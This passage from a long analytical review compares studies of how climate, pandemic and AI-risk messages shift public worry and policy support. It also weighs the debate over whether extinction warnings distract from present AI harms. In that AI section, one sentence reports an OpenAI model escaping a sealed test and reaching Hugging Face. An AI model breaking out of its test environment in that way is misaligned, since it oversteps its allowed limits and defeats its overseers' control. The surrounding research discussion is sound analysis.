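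Vlasceanu and colleagues recommend tailoring messages to each audience, including by country. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), Kim Doell, a neuroscientist on the team, shared a hunch that the overall effects were so small because the samples were so varied. For example, the article reports that the message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9 per cent in Romania and lowered it by 5 per cent in Canada. However, the study had only 411 Romanian participants, or about 34 per group. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a difference of nine points on the policy scale. The Canadian groups had about 97 people each, and chance could also explain the fall there. These national figures justify further tests in both countries but are too uncertain to be a good basis for choosing a message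 in either.

### Messages for political action in the United States

Policy support and tree planting leave out much of what a campaign for new laws needs, such as petitions and letters to legislators. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, measured these in an experiment on 31,324 US residents, whom they recruited to match the population on characteristics such as age and race. They compared 17 interventions with a control group on three kinds of advocacy:

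- **Public:** signing up for a newsletter, sharing a video, and committing to talk about climate change or join a march.
- **Political:** signing a petition, writing to a representative, and committing to support climate-friendly politicians.
- **Financial:** donating to a climate organisation and committing to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels.

The most consistently effective intervention described successful campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others. It raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points (8 to 12) and political advocacy by 6 (4 to 8). Follow-up experiments suggested that neither message worked as well alone.

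None of the 17 was a frightening text without a remedy, so the experiment did not retest the doom-and-gloom message. The closest was a warning about rising seas, stronger hurricanes and ruined food supplies, followed by solutions and a question about whether action would make the world fairer. It did worse than the hopeful message about successful campaigns. On this evidence, a frightening message with a remedy is not the best choice for advocacy. But the two messages also differed in their examples and writing tasks, so fear may not be why the warning did worse.

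An intervention closer to immediate-harm framing corrected people's beliefs about what climate change costs households and had them write about the problem that would most disrupt their everyday lives. It raised commitments to fly less and eat less beef by 6 percentage points (3 to 9), more than any other intervention did. These commitments fit a message about household life, but they are quite different from support for a law.

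Here too, the interventions ranked differently depending on the outcome. The researchers included the letter to a future generation as a benchmark because it had done well in the earlier study. Its effect on public advocacy was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but among Democrats it increased financial advocacy more than any other intervention. An appeal to protect the American way of life was not among the best on any of the three combined measures, but it was the most effective at getting people to write letters to their representatives, which the researchers then delivered. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise the share who wrote from 41 per cent in the control group to about 47 per cent.

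The American experiment may also help explain the fall in tree planting. Goldwert and colleagues put their outcomes in random order and found that people did steadily less the later a request came, probably because they were tired or losing attention. In the 63-country study, the tree task always came last. The control group would get tired too, so tiredness would lower tree planting relative to the control group only if an intervention was more tiring than the Dickens passage, as the long exercises probably were.

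The evidence on donations conflicts. In Goldwert's experiment, an appeal to keep America's land pure and sacred raised donations by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that, in a separate experiment on 13,000 Americans, a similar appeal strengthened climate beliefs, but the messages tested did not affect donations. It is also unknown how long any of these effects last. Goldwert's team contacted participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell whether the messages still had an effect.

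## Climate: presenting the problem as one of health, jobs or place

Campaigners can also link climate change to things people already care about, such as their health, their work or the place where they live. They hope that people who see the environment as a remote concern will respond to messages about asthma, wages or a flooded high street. This is the closest climate equivalent to immediate-harm framing, although many of these messages focus more on the benefits of acting on climate change than on its harms.

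### Four reasons for the same policy

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Each person read one of four justifications for climate policy. The conventional justification was that the policy would reduce the risks of climate change. The others were that it would help the economy, build stronger communities or improve public health.

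The researchers then combined survey answers into three measures: support for government policy, behavioural intentions and "environmental citizenship". The last two measured how willing people were to get involved themselves. None of the alternative justifications had a significant effect on any of the three measures, and sceptics responded no better than anyone else. In the first experiment, some of the larger estimates for people who did not consider climate change serious were negative, though these too could have been due to chance.

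This was surprising because Bain and colleagues had reported in 2012 that talking about economic and community benefits could win over people who denied climate change. Bernauer and McGrath modelled their citizenship measure and their texts on risk, the economy and community closely on Bain's, but did not get the same result.

The two experiments compared the new justifications with the conventional one, so they show that health and jobs were no better than climate risk as reasons for the policy. They don't show that any of the four justifications fails to persuade. They could also have missed a modest difference. Even if both experiments were pooled and readers were divided evenly among the texts, the margin of error on a comparison would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which is about how much the letter to a future generation raised policy support in the 63-country study.

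Bernauer and McGrath suggest that framing had little effect because participants were "pre-treated". Americans had already heard years of competing claims about climate policy, mostly from sources that suited their existing views, so one more paragraph in a survey could add little. Ideology, income and social norms also shape people's views, and a message can't change those. If so, framing should work better on people who know little about the issue or have weak opinions. The experiments offer little support for this, since effects did not differ significantly between people with more and less awareness of climate change, though such subgroups are small.

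They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because switching would use up money and public attention for an uncertain gain. That advice is sensible when two messages work equally well and one is already in use, but it is less helpful to a campaign that has no message yet.

They also found that people who did not see climate change as a serious problem overwhelmingly rejected personal involvement, but a considerable share of them supported government action. This suggests that people don't have to be worried about a problem to back a law addressing it.

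### Health: feelings, preferences and policy

When Climate Home News reported these results, it contrasted them with a 2012 paper in which a focus on public health had inspired hope. In that experiment, 1,127 Americans each read a news article of about 610 words that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, national security or health. All three articles covered the risks and the benefits of action. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful and on those that made them angry, and the researchers counted the clicks.

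The health article drew the most hopeful clicks and the fewest angry ones, though the differences in hope were only marginally significant. The security article angered people who already doubted climate change, which is a problem for campaigners who expect a security framing to appeal to conservatives.

These results don't contradict Bernauer and McGrath's, because feeling hopeful about a sentence is different from supporting a law. The passage that the health group most often chose as hopeful (57 per cent) also proposed a remedy, redesigning towns so that people could walk and cycle more, with less pollution and fewer traffic deaths. The experiment therefore can't show that a warning about illness would have produced the same hope.

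In another experiment, 972 participants read about extreme floods in a country they felt affinity for, floods in a country they felt little affinity for, or climate change and flooding in general. The first group had the strongest emotional reactions, but the groups did not differ in risk perception, policy support or behaviour. This is good evidence that framing studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes.

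In a larger experiment in October 2020, Dasandi, Graham and colleagues showed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States five pairs of short statements (*Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, 2022). Each statement presented climate change as a threat or climate action as an opportunity, in terms of health, the environment, the economy or migration. The statements also varied in who would feel the effects (from "you personally" to the whole world) and when (now, by 2030 or by 2050). For each pair, people picked the statement that would make them more likely to support climate policies. These choices show which statements people thought were more persuasive, but they are easy to misread as a measure of policy support.

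People favoured environmental statements in all five countries and health statements in all but Germany, where the result was not significant. They avoided migration statements everywhere. The economic theme made no significant difference in any country. People in China, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred opportunity statements to threat statements, but Germans preferred threat statements and Indians showed no clear preference. Among people unconcerned about climate change, health and opportunity statements also did better than average.

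As Dasandi and colleagues acknowledge, this measures which message people think would persuade them, and they may be wrong. Respondents also had to choose one statement even if neither appealed to them. Four themes would each win half the time whether they were all equally persuasive or all useless, so the middling score for the economy doesn't mean that economic messages have no effect. Because people avoided migration, the other themes also won more often than they would have against stronger competition. The survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health may have been on people's minds more than usual.

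The Climate Opinion Research Exchange ran a more recent randomised trial for Wellcome, a health foundation, in September and October 2025. It tested 12 messages about climate and health against four traditional climate messages on more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa, according to the Mail & Guardian. The newspaper called the health messages "twice as effective", and ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* (2026) made the stronger claim that a focus on health "doubles public support".

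The summary in the Global Climate and Health Alliance's press release, *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026), makes a narrower claim than the headline. It states that evidence of health risks raised support "twice as often" as other messages did, which describes how often the messages worked rather than how much they raised support. If health messages raised support in eight tests out of ten and the others in four, they would work twice as often even if every increase was a single point out of 100. The trial still suggests that warnings about health can raise support for climate action in some countries, and it is a reason not to generalise from Bernauer and McGrath's American participants.

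According to Wellcome, a review it commissioned from a George Mason University team also found the wider evidence on health messages largely positive. The exceptions included messages whose audience had trouble identifying with the people harmed. Stressing that some groups are especially vulnerable could even reduce concern among everyone else. According to *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, the most effective messages combine risks with solutions and a clear call to action.

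The evidence for effects on action is weaker. The American advocacy experiment by Goldwert and colleagues included a warning that climate change is the biggest threat to global health this century, and a separate message that climate action would bring jobs, growth and better health. Neither ranked first on any of the combined measures of advocacy or on lifestyle commitments. The health warning seemed to increase financial advocacy, but the effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

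### Making a distant problem feel close

Campaigners often show a local flood instead of melting ice, on the theory that psychological distance keeps people from engaging with climate change. This usually changes the kind of damage as well as its location. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018) varied distance alone in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* In two experiments, Americans completed a visual task that made the Maldives, a low-lying island nation, seem either relatively near or far away. In the second experiment, participants also watched and summarised a video about the threat climate change poses to the islands.

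The task led people in the "near" group to judge the Maldives to be closer and to describe the damage there more concretely, but they were no more supportive of climate policy than the "far" group. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a systematic review, reports that this study had 251 participants and measured policy support on a 12-item scale. If the participants were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error would be about 0.25 standard deviations, so a small benefit remains possible.

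In a replication with 415 students in Singapore, the near version again made the islands feel closer. It raised policy support among liberals in the first of two samples, but in the second, liberals were more supportive whichever version they saw. The researchers concluded that reducing the perceived distance was not enough and might widen political divisions.

These experiments test the effect of distance well, but they don't closely resemble a local campaign because the victims were islanders in both versions. Heinz, Koessler and Engel (2023), in *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, came closer to a local campaign by changing the victim. They had 383 people in Germany read an interview with a flood victim, either Paul Weber in Germany or Samudra Sudarshan in India, with otherwise identical wording. People were more willing to sign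 a climate petition after reading about the German victim, but they did not donate more or approve more strongly of climate policies.

Heinz and colleagues suggest why studies like these so often find no effect. A faraway disaster may seem less relevant but also more severe, and the two reactions could cancel out. If bringing a danger closer also makes it seem less severe, this would be a problem for immediate-harm messages generally.

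Studies with larger samples found similar results. In *Taking climate change here and now* (2018), an experiment on 1,086 adults, a nearby and familiar example narrowed the ideological gap in how people perceived climate change, but policy support still varied with people's worldview and environmental values, whichever example they read. The distance-reducing exercise in the 63-country study raised policy support slightly, but it also had people write about their own families and communities.

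Presenting climate change as near may change few people's views, because many already see it that way. According to Lab Manager, a team led by Anne van Valkengoed gathered opinion polls, some covering more than 100,000 people in 121 countries, and found that over half of participants already believed climate change was happening now or would happen soon. Telling them so gives them little new information. Bernauer and McGrath made a similar argument about justifications for policy.

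A danger can also be close in time or close to the reader personally, and people responded to these differently in Dasandi's experiment. In every country but China, they preferred statements about effects happening now to statements about 2050. But people in Germany, India and the United Kingdom were put off by the claim that climate change would affect them personally, and in those countries and China people preferred statements about the whole world. Perhaps they had not experienced the harms described but could believe that others had. A message could therefore gain appeal by describing a present danger, but lose some of it by telling readers that they are personally in danger.

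### From green jobs to jobs lost to AI

A green-jobs message promises a benefit from the policy, while a warning that AI will replace call-centre staff describes a harm from the technology. The weak results for green jobs therefore don't predict how well warnings about AI and unemployment will work. A closer AI equivalent of green jobs would be a promise that safety rules will create work for inspectors and auditors.

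The difference may matter. BriefGlance's *The Climate Code*, an article about a guide for climate campaigners, reports that messages about the direct consequences of climate change were twice as effective at increasing support for action as a "side door" approach based on jobs. The article is promotional and is weak evidence by itself. Dasandi's economic statements included both threats and opportunities, but the main results average the two, and the researchers left combinations of frames for future work.

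Health warnings are therefore a better guide than green-jobs messages to how a warning about job losses from AI would work. They suggest that it would stir feelings more reliably than it would raise support for a law, and that any advantage over a general warning about AI would be modest. An experiment with 200 people per message would probably be too small to detect that advantage. The warning might also have less effect on people who can't picture themselves or anyone like them losing work to a machine, and a campaign that singled out a few vulnerable trades could reassure everybody else.

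It is harder to judge whether people have already absorbed the message. Those who have read for years that AI will take jobs may learn little from another warning. But if opinions about AI rules are less settled than American opinions about climate policy were in 2016, there is more room to change them. Only experiments that use job-loss messages about AI can show which of these matters more.

The climate studies also can't show which AI policies a job-loss message would help. Better health, new jobs and a safer climate are all reasons to cut emissions, so climate researchers could change the justification and keep the policy the same. That is harder to do with AI. Fear of unemployment is an obvious reason to support retraining or a tax on automation, but a much less obvious reason to test new models for their ability to help build biological weapons. A job-loss message could therefore raise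 support for retraining or the tax without raising support for testing. It could even reduce support for regulation among people who think strict rules would eliminate jobs, much as Dasandi and colleagues suspect that talk of the economy reminded some people of what climate policy would cost.

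## Pandemic: loss messages in 84 countries, and who proposes the policy

The 63-country climate study didn't measure every participant's emotions, so it didn't show whether the most worrying message also increased policy support the most. A COVID-19 experiment reported in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) measured emotions and policy support in all participants. Between April and September 2020, the researchers recruited 15,929 people in 84 countries, about a third through survey panels and the rest through a network of research groups.

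### The same advice with a different opening line

Everyone read the same four pieces of advice, adapted from the World Health Organization: stay at home unless absolutely necessary, avoid all but essential shops, cover your mouth and nose in public, and isolate completely after exposure to the virus. Only the line above the advice differed. Some people read that there was "so much to gain" and that they could protect themselves and others by taking these steps. The rest read that there was "so much to lose" and that they could endanger themselves and others by not taking them. Each line came in three wordings (neutral, addressed to "you", and about health) so that the result would not depend on a single phrase. Similar wording introduced the questions that followed.

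People then rated how likely they were to follow the advice and how much they agreed with five statements about policy. Three favoured strong government action, such as doing everything possible to stop the virus "even if it severely limits daily activities for citizens". The other two favoured leaving decisions to individuals. Finally, people rated how anxious, afraid and fearful the advice made them feel, and chose whether to receive more information about COVID-19.

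| | Loss wording compared with gain wording | In standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | Up 0.28 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 7) | Up 0.03 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| Support for strong government action (1 to 7) | Up 0.04 | 0.03 (0.002 to 0.06) |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (1 to 7) | Up 0.01 | 0.004 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
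| Wanting more information | Down 1.2 percentage points | −0.008 (−0.02 to 0.004) |

The loss wording made people clearly more anxious in all three versions, and the effect varied little between countries. The increase was nearly one and a half times the difference in anxiety between people who reported personal exposure to COVID-19 and people who didn't. Dorison and colleagues analysed the anxiety ratings in 162 defensible ways, and the loss wording raised anxiety in every one.

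Views on policy barely changed. Even at the top of its interval, the rise in support for government action was about a quarter of the rise in anxiety. A ceiling effect could have hidden a change in intentions, which averaged 6.47 out of 7. It is a less convincing explanation for the policy result, because support for government action averaged 5.67 and many people could have given a higher rating.

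Everyone read the advice with one of the two opening lines, so the experiment can't show whether the talk of losses alarmed people or the talk of gains calmed them. It also measured anxiety within minutes, while the wording was still in front of people, so the effect may have faded quickly.

### What loss wording can tell us about catastrophe

The contrast between loss and gain differs from the one between catastrophic and immediate-harm framing, because "AI could wipe out humanity" and "AI could take your job" both describe losses. The two opening lines also described the same disease at the same moment with the same four remedies, and neither mentioned mass death. The loss line mostly restated the gain line in terms of losses, whereas a catastrophic message gives readers a worse outcome to think about.

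We therefore can't use the experiment to predict whether a warning about extinction would be more effective than a warning about jobs. But it shows, more precisely than any of the climate studies, that a message can make people more anxious while hardly changing what they want the government to do.

Dorison and colleagues conclude that health officials should prefer gain wording, which worked about as well as loss wording and upset people less. That is good advice for officials who want people to wear masks. It is less clearly right for campaigners who want a neglected danger to rank higher among the public's concerns, because the experiment didn't measure salience. Participants had also heard about COVID-19 for months, and Dorison and colleagues leave open whether loss wording would have more effect on a new issue, where people have not settled their opinions. Rules on AI may be such an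 issue for many people.

*Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis* (Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo, 2021), a smaller study, found a similar split between seeing a danger and acting on it. Its 319 participants chose the messages they thought most effective for different purposes. They favored loss-framed health messages for raising perceived risk and gain-framed ones for increasing people's intention to protect themselves. As in Dasandi's climate experiment, these choices only show what people think would work.

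### "Millions will die" or "we can save millions"

*Emotional responses to prosocial messages increase willingness to self-isolate* (Heffner, Vives and FeldmanHall, 2021) includes a threatening message that is much closer to catastrophic framing. It began "The coronavirus is coming for you" and described hospitals turning patients away, exhausted staff breaking down and millions of deaths. It ended by calling social distancing the only way to prevent the crisis. The prosocial message, which appealed to concern for other people, asked readers to help save the most vulnerable and told them that "by self-isolating we can save millions of lives".

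The threatening message combined catastrophe with immediate harm by predicting mass death and placing the danger at the reader's own hospital. Both messages offered a remedy people could carry out themselves, so the results don't show how people respond to a warning that offers no such remedy.

Between 24 and 26 March 2020, 955 Americans read both messages, always the threatening one first, with several questionnaires in between. After each message, they placed their feelings on a grid running from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to highly alert. They also rated their willingness to self-isolate on a scale from 0 to 100.

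The threatening message gave people very unpleasant feelings and left them more agitated, while the prosocial message gave them fairly pleasant feelings. Willingness to self-isolate was almost identical, at 93.75 after the threat and 93.81 after the prosocial appeal. The margin of error on that difference is only about half a point, but the result is less informative than it looks because people were already close to the top of the scale and may have repeated their first answer the second time.

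Heffner and colleagues also report that each message increased willingness to self-isolate by about 0.4 standard deviations. They reached this figure by subtracting how much people said they were already staying at home (87.3 out of 100) from how willing they said they were to self-isolate. But a nurse could be entirely willing to isolate and still go to work every day, so the two answers could have differed without any message. Testing whether the messages had an effect would require a comparison group that read neither.

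In the experiment, a frightening message showed no advantage over a kinder one among people who were already staying at home. FeldmanHall, Heffner and Vives (2020) went further than this result supports in an account for general readers, presenting it as good news for anyone who wants to change behaviour without "fear mongering tactics". The experiment also measured willingness to make a personal sacrifice, not support for a law. People might be willing to isolate whatever they read but differ on whether the government should make everyone do so.

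### The same policy from different sponsors

A message about a law usually also names the people proposing it. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the proposer affects support, using August 2020 surveys of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

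Each person read one of two plans, both with social distancing and lockdowns. The health plan had stricter rules and an 18-month lockdown, and aimed mainly to keep case numbers down. The economic plan had fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown, and aimed to recover the economy as much as possible without a new surge in cases. Depending on the reader, the researchers attributed the same plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. The politicians varied by country. Americans read about Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and Brazilians about Fernando Haddad or Jair Bolsonaro, according to CU Boulder's *When it comes to managing COVID, people place party over policy*.

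People rated the plan and four of its parts from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). In a second experiment, around the time of that November's US presidential election, 2,463 of the American participants rated a plan for distributing vaccines. One version put Americans first, and the other shared vaccines among countries in proportion to population.

| Who proposed the plan | Average support for lockdown plans, seven countries | Average support for vaccine plans, United States |
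|---|---|---|
| Politicians on the respondent's side | 1.00 | 1.13 among Democrats, 1.36 among Republicans |
| Experts | 0.99 | 0.96 for experts and the coalition combined |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 | (see above) |
| Politicians on the other side | 0.66 | −0.15 among Democrats, −0.05 among Republicans |

In the seven countries, people's support for a lockdown plan was about a third of a point lower when the other political side proposed it than when their own side did. If equal numbers of people saw each sponsor, this difference is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, several times the largest effect on policy views compatible with the loss-wording experiment's results. The United States was not significantly more polarized than the average. The effect was largest in Sweden and Italy and almost absent in the United Kingdom.

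In the main experiment, average support was 1.26 for the health plan, which had the longer lockdown, and 0.49 for the economic plan. That gap was more than twice as large as the one between friendly and opposing politicians. People's views of the health plan also depended less on who had proposed it. These results don't fit what Leaf Van Boven, the senior researcher, told CU Boulder, which was that people are "much more swayed by who the policy represents" than by what the policy is.

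Van Boven's description does fit the vaccine experiment. Changing the politicians moved support by 1.3 points among Democrats and 1.4 among Republicans, while average support for the two plans differed by only 0.6 points. The election may have made party loyalty more important, or people may have had weaker views about sharing vaccines abroad than about lockdowns at home. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

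Experts' plans did not win more support than plans from a respondent's own politicians, even though people liked and trusted experts more. But unlike politicians, experts did not put off the other side. Because every plan had a named sponsor, it is unclear whether experts raised support or opposing politicians lowered it. Either way, a bill that needs votes from both parties is safer if experts or a coalition propose it than if one party's leaders do.

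That advice assumes that the public sees experts as neutral, but experts can be divided too. *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that political ideology predicted what American critical care doctors believed about COVID-19 treatments, as it did for the general public. The doctors' differences were related to which partisan cable news they preferred, not to how much scientific research they had seen. Many of the best-known AI experts also work for the companies that the rules would restrict, which gives people another reason to doubt their neutrality.

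### Preparing for a pandemic that hasn't happened

The experiments by Dorison, Heffner and Flores all took place in 2020, during the pandemic. People were already seeing overwhelmed hospitals on the news, so messages could add little to their fear, and most were already following the advice. Support for preparing for a future pandemic is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe because the harm is still to come, although anyone asked about it since 2020 can remember the last pandemic.

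Hayashi, Morikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Views in a Pandemic*, surveyed 15,600 people in Japan in February 2024, after the World Health Organization had ended the global emergency. They randomly assigned people to one of two control groups or to one of 12 short messages with a chart, styled like a television news graphic. The messages gave good or bad news about infections, the economy or social life during COVID-19. People then said how the government should balance infection control against social and economic activity in a similar future pandemic, and how many months of emergency restrictions they would impose in Tokyo.

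Bad news about infections, such as rising deaths or symptoms lasting more than two months in one in seven patients, made people favour stricter control and longer restrictions. News of the slow economic recovery or the rise in suicides made them give more priority to economic and social activity. In general, bad news changed opinions more than good news.

Unlike the loss wording, these messages gave people facts about a particular harm, and policy views did change. The direction of the change depended on the harm. A message about suicides can be as distressing as one about deaths from the virus, but it made people less supportive of strict rules. Campaigners therefore need to know which policy their audience connects with a harm, as well as how alarming the harm is.

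Alarm can't be the whole explanation, because good news about the economy also made people give the economy more priority. Perhaps any mention of the economy reminded people that they cared about it. Consistent with this, an additional experiment by Hayashi and colleagues found that the information mainly changed how much people valued health compared with social and economic life, and had little effect through their beliefs about what restrictions would cost.

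All of these effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the same people again about two weeks later. This evidence is stronger than that from Goldwert's climate experiment, because 92 per cent of participants answered the follow-up survey, compared with a quarter in Goldwert's. A single message shortly before a vote might still matter, but a campaign that expects to wait months for a law would have to keep repeating its message.

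Reminders of a past disaster also seem to raise support for some kinds of policy more than others. *Priming COVID-19's consequences can increase support for investments in public health* (2023) reports an experiment in Italy, Germany and the United States. Half the respondents read about the pandemic's impact before answering questions on public health. Those respondents were more supportive of government spending on health programmes at home and abroad, regardless of party. The reminder did not consistently raise support for more intrusive policies on problems such as smoking or HIV/AIDS.

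People may be more willing to pay for protection than to accept rules. But the intrusive policies dealt with other health problems, so the reminder may also have seemed less relevant. Under either explanation, fear of an AI disaster may not raise support for every kind of AI rule. However, most proposed AI rules would restrict companies rather than the respondents, which may make them easier to accept than rules on smoking.

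In three American survey experiments, Ali examined support for income redistribution, a policy still further from the disease itself. Information about the pandemic's severity did not change people's policy views. Telling people that COVID-19 fell disproportionately on Black and Hispanic communities reduced support for redistribution, mainly among Republicans. In a later experiment, in March 2021, the same emphasis no longer changed Republicans' views, but it reduced support for redistributive taxes among other people. These findings matter for immediate-harm framing because most readers of a warning about biased algorithms also learn that the victims belong to another group.

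Campaigners can also try to convince people that preparation works, without making the threat seem worse. Weller and Jamieson (2023) tested this in *Correcting Myopia*, using two online experiments with more than 3,400 people. Information about how well preparedness works raised support for it, even among people who had thought public health programmes ineffective. The threat-and-efficacy model predicts this result for people who already take a danger seriously. The same effect may be harder to achieve for AI, because health officials can point to programmes that have worked, while no law has yet been shown to prevent an AI catastrophe.

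In an American experiment on paying to vaccinate the rest of the world, a warning about the virus and a message about economic benefits increased support by similar amounts. Nair and Peyton (2022), in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, combined three measures of support: how much of the estimated $50 billion cost the United States should pay, whether people would sign a petition to Congress, and how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to COVAX, the international vaccine programme. The message about economic benefits raised this combined measure by 0.16 standard deviations, and the warning that the virus could mutate raised it by 0.12. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so the difference is too small to show which message worked better. Unlike in Dorison's experiment, a message about a future danger increased support for a policy,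 perhaps because it gave people a reason for that policy that they had not considered.

Some evidence suggests that support for preparedness is also less vulnerable to party loyalties than support for Flores's vaccine plans was. Bankman-Fried and Winter, in *Support For Investing in Pandemic Preparedness is Resilient to Partisan Arguments*, describe a poll of likely American voters in the summer of 2021 about spending $30 billion on preparedness. Support stayed high both when the question presented the proposal in partisan terms and when voters read arguments on both sides. But Guarding Against Pandemics, one of the two groups behind the poll, was campaigning for such spending, and the Delta variant was spreading at the time.

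More recent polling suggests that people can support restrictions despite considerable distrust. *Americans' support for future pandemic policies* reports a 2024 survey of 1,017 adults about a future pandemic. According to the de Beaumont Foundation's *Most Americans support pandemic policies but have concerns about implementation*, 71 per cent would be likely to support mask requirements, 68 per cent temporary school closures and 67 per cent closing indoor restaurants. Yet roughly 80 per cent were concerned that such policies would serve political or business interests. If those figures are right, at least half of the respondents would be likely to support a mask requirement while worrying about the motives behind it.

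## AI: whether talk of extinction reduces worry about present harms

In Hayashi's Japanese survey, news about suicides or a slow economic recovery led people to give infection control less priority. Attention to one harm can therefore lower the weight people give to another. Many critics of extinction warnings argue that the same happens with AI, and that talk of human extinction distracts the public and lawmakers from harms AI already causes. If they are right, a catastrophic message can do damage even when it persuades people, by weakening the case for rules on biased algorithms, deepfakes or job losses.

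### The distraction argument and a reply to it

Before ChatGPT appeared, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors also complained that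 it spurs countries to race one another and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued more bluntly for focusing on present harms, listing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that company laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a milder view from the House of Lords, which thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, but would not rule out catastrophic risks.

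After a new round of warnings from former employees of the AI company Anthropic, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, called for urgent laws against fraud, AI-made child abuse images and political deepfakes. Ball accepts that many of those giving the warnings believe them, but he cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's point that their claims can become a "smokescreen" whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also thinks such claims misplace blame. When an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test and reached the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said it had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's poor security.

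These critics make claims about what the public worries about, what the news covers, which harms lawmakers address, and whom people hold responsible. Hanna and Bender are mainly concerned with lawmakers. A survey experiment can test the claim about public worry, but it provides much less evidence about the other claims.

In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial within a month. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) developed that reply into a general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on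 acceptable risk based on commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. On this view, anyone who sets extinction aside has to be extremely sure that it won't happen, and Nature's editors had nothing like the expertise to be that sure.

One objection is that the rule would make people take any imagined disaster seriously, as long as it was big enough. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now can restrict later choices.

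This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks extinction deserves no attention. It doesn't settle the factual question of whether attention to extinction takes something away from other harms. Price accepts that time and money are limited. A critic could fully agree with "big bang, low bar" and still believe that the warnings disadvantage people whom AI is harming today.

### Climate change and COVID-19

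The usual reason for expecting talk of extinction to reduce worry about present harms is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Earlier studies had found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, and the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether it would fall again.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019. In June 2020, three months into lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the results can't come from a difference in who answered, as it could if two different groups had been polled.

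Three of people's four ratings of the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. People became slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change is real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. When asked about the United Kingdom alone, almost equal numbers chose each.

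People talked about climate change much less during the pandemic, but they continued to rate it about as serious as before. The share of tweets from identifiable places in the United Kingdom that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

The study has no comparison group, because the pandemic affected everyone in the country. Evensen and colleagues note that the 14 months between the surveys also included large climate protests, wildfires in Australia and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions. These events might have raised concern by about as much as COVID-19 lowered it. The researchers think this unlikely, since the pandemic affected people's lives far more directly, and people who had heard about the events changed their ratings no more than people who hadn't. A more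 basic limitation is that the questions measured risk perception, not worry.

Other research also points to a difference between attention and worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the onset of COVID-19 to test whether people have a finite pool of worry and whether they have a finite pool of attention. It concluded that the pool of attention may exist, but found limited evidence for the pool of worry. The wider evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites some studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and others in which it fell during armed conflicts.

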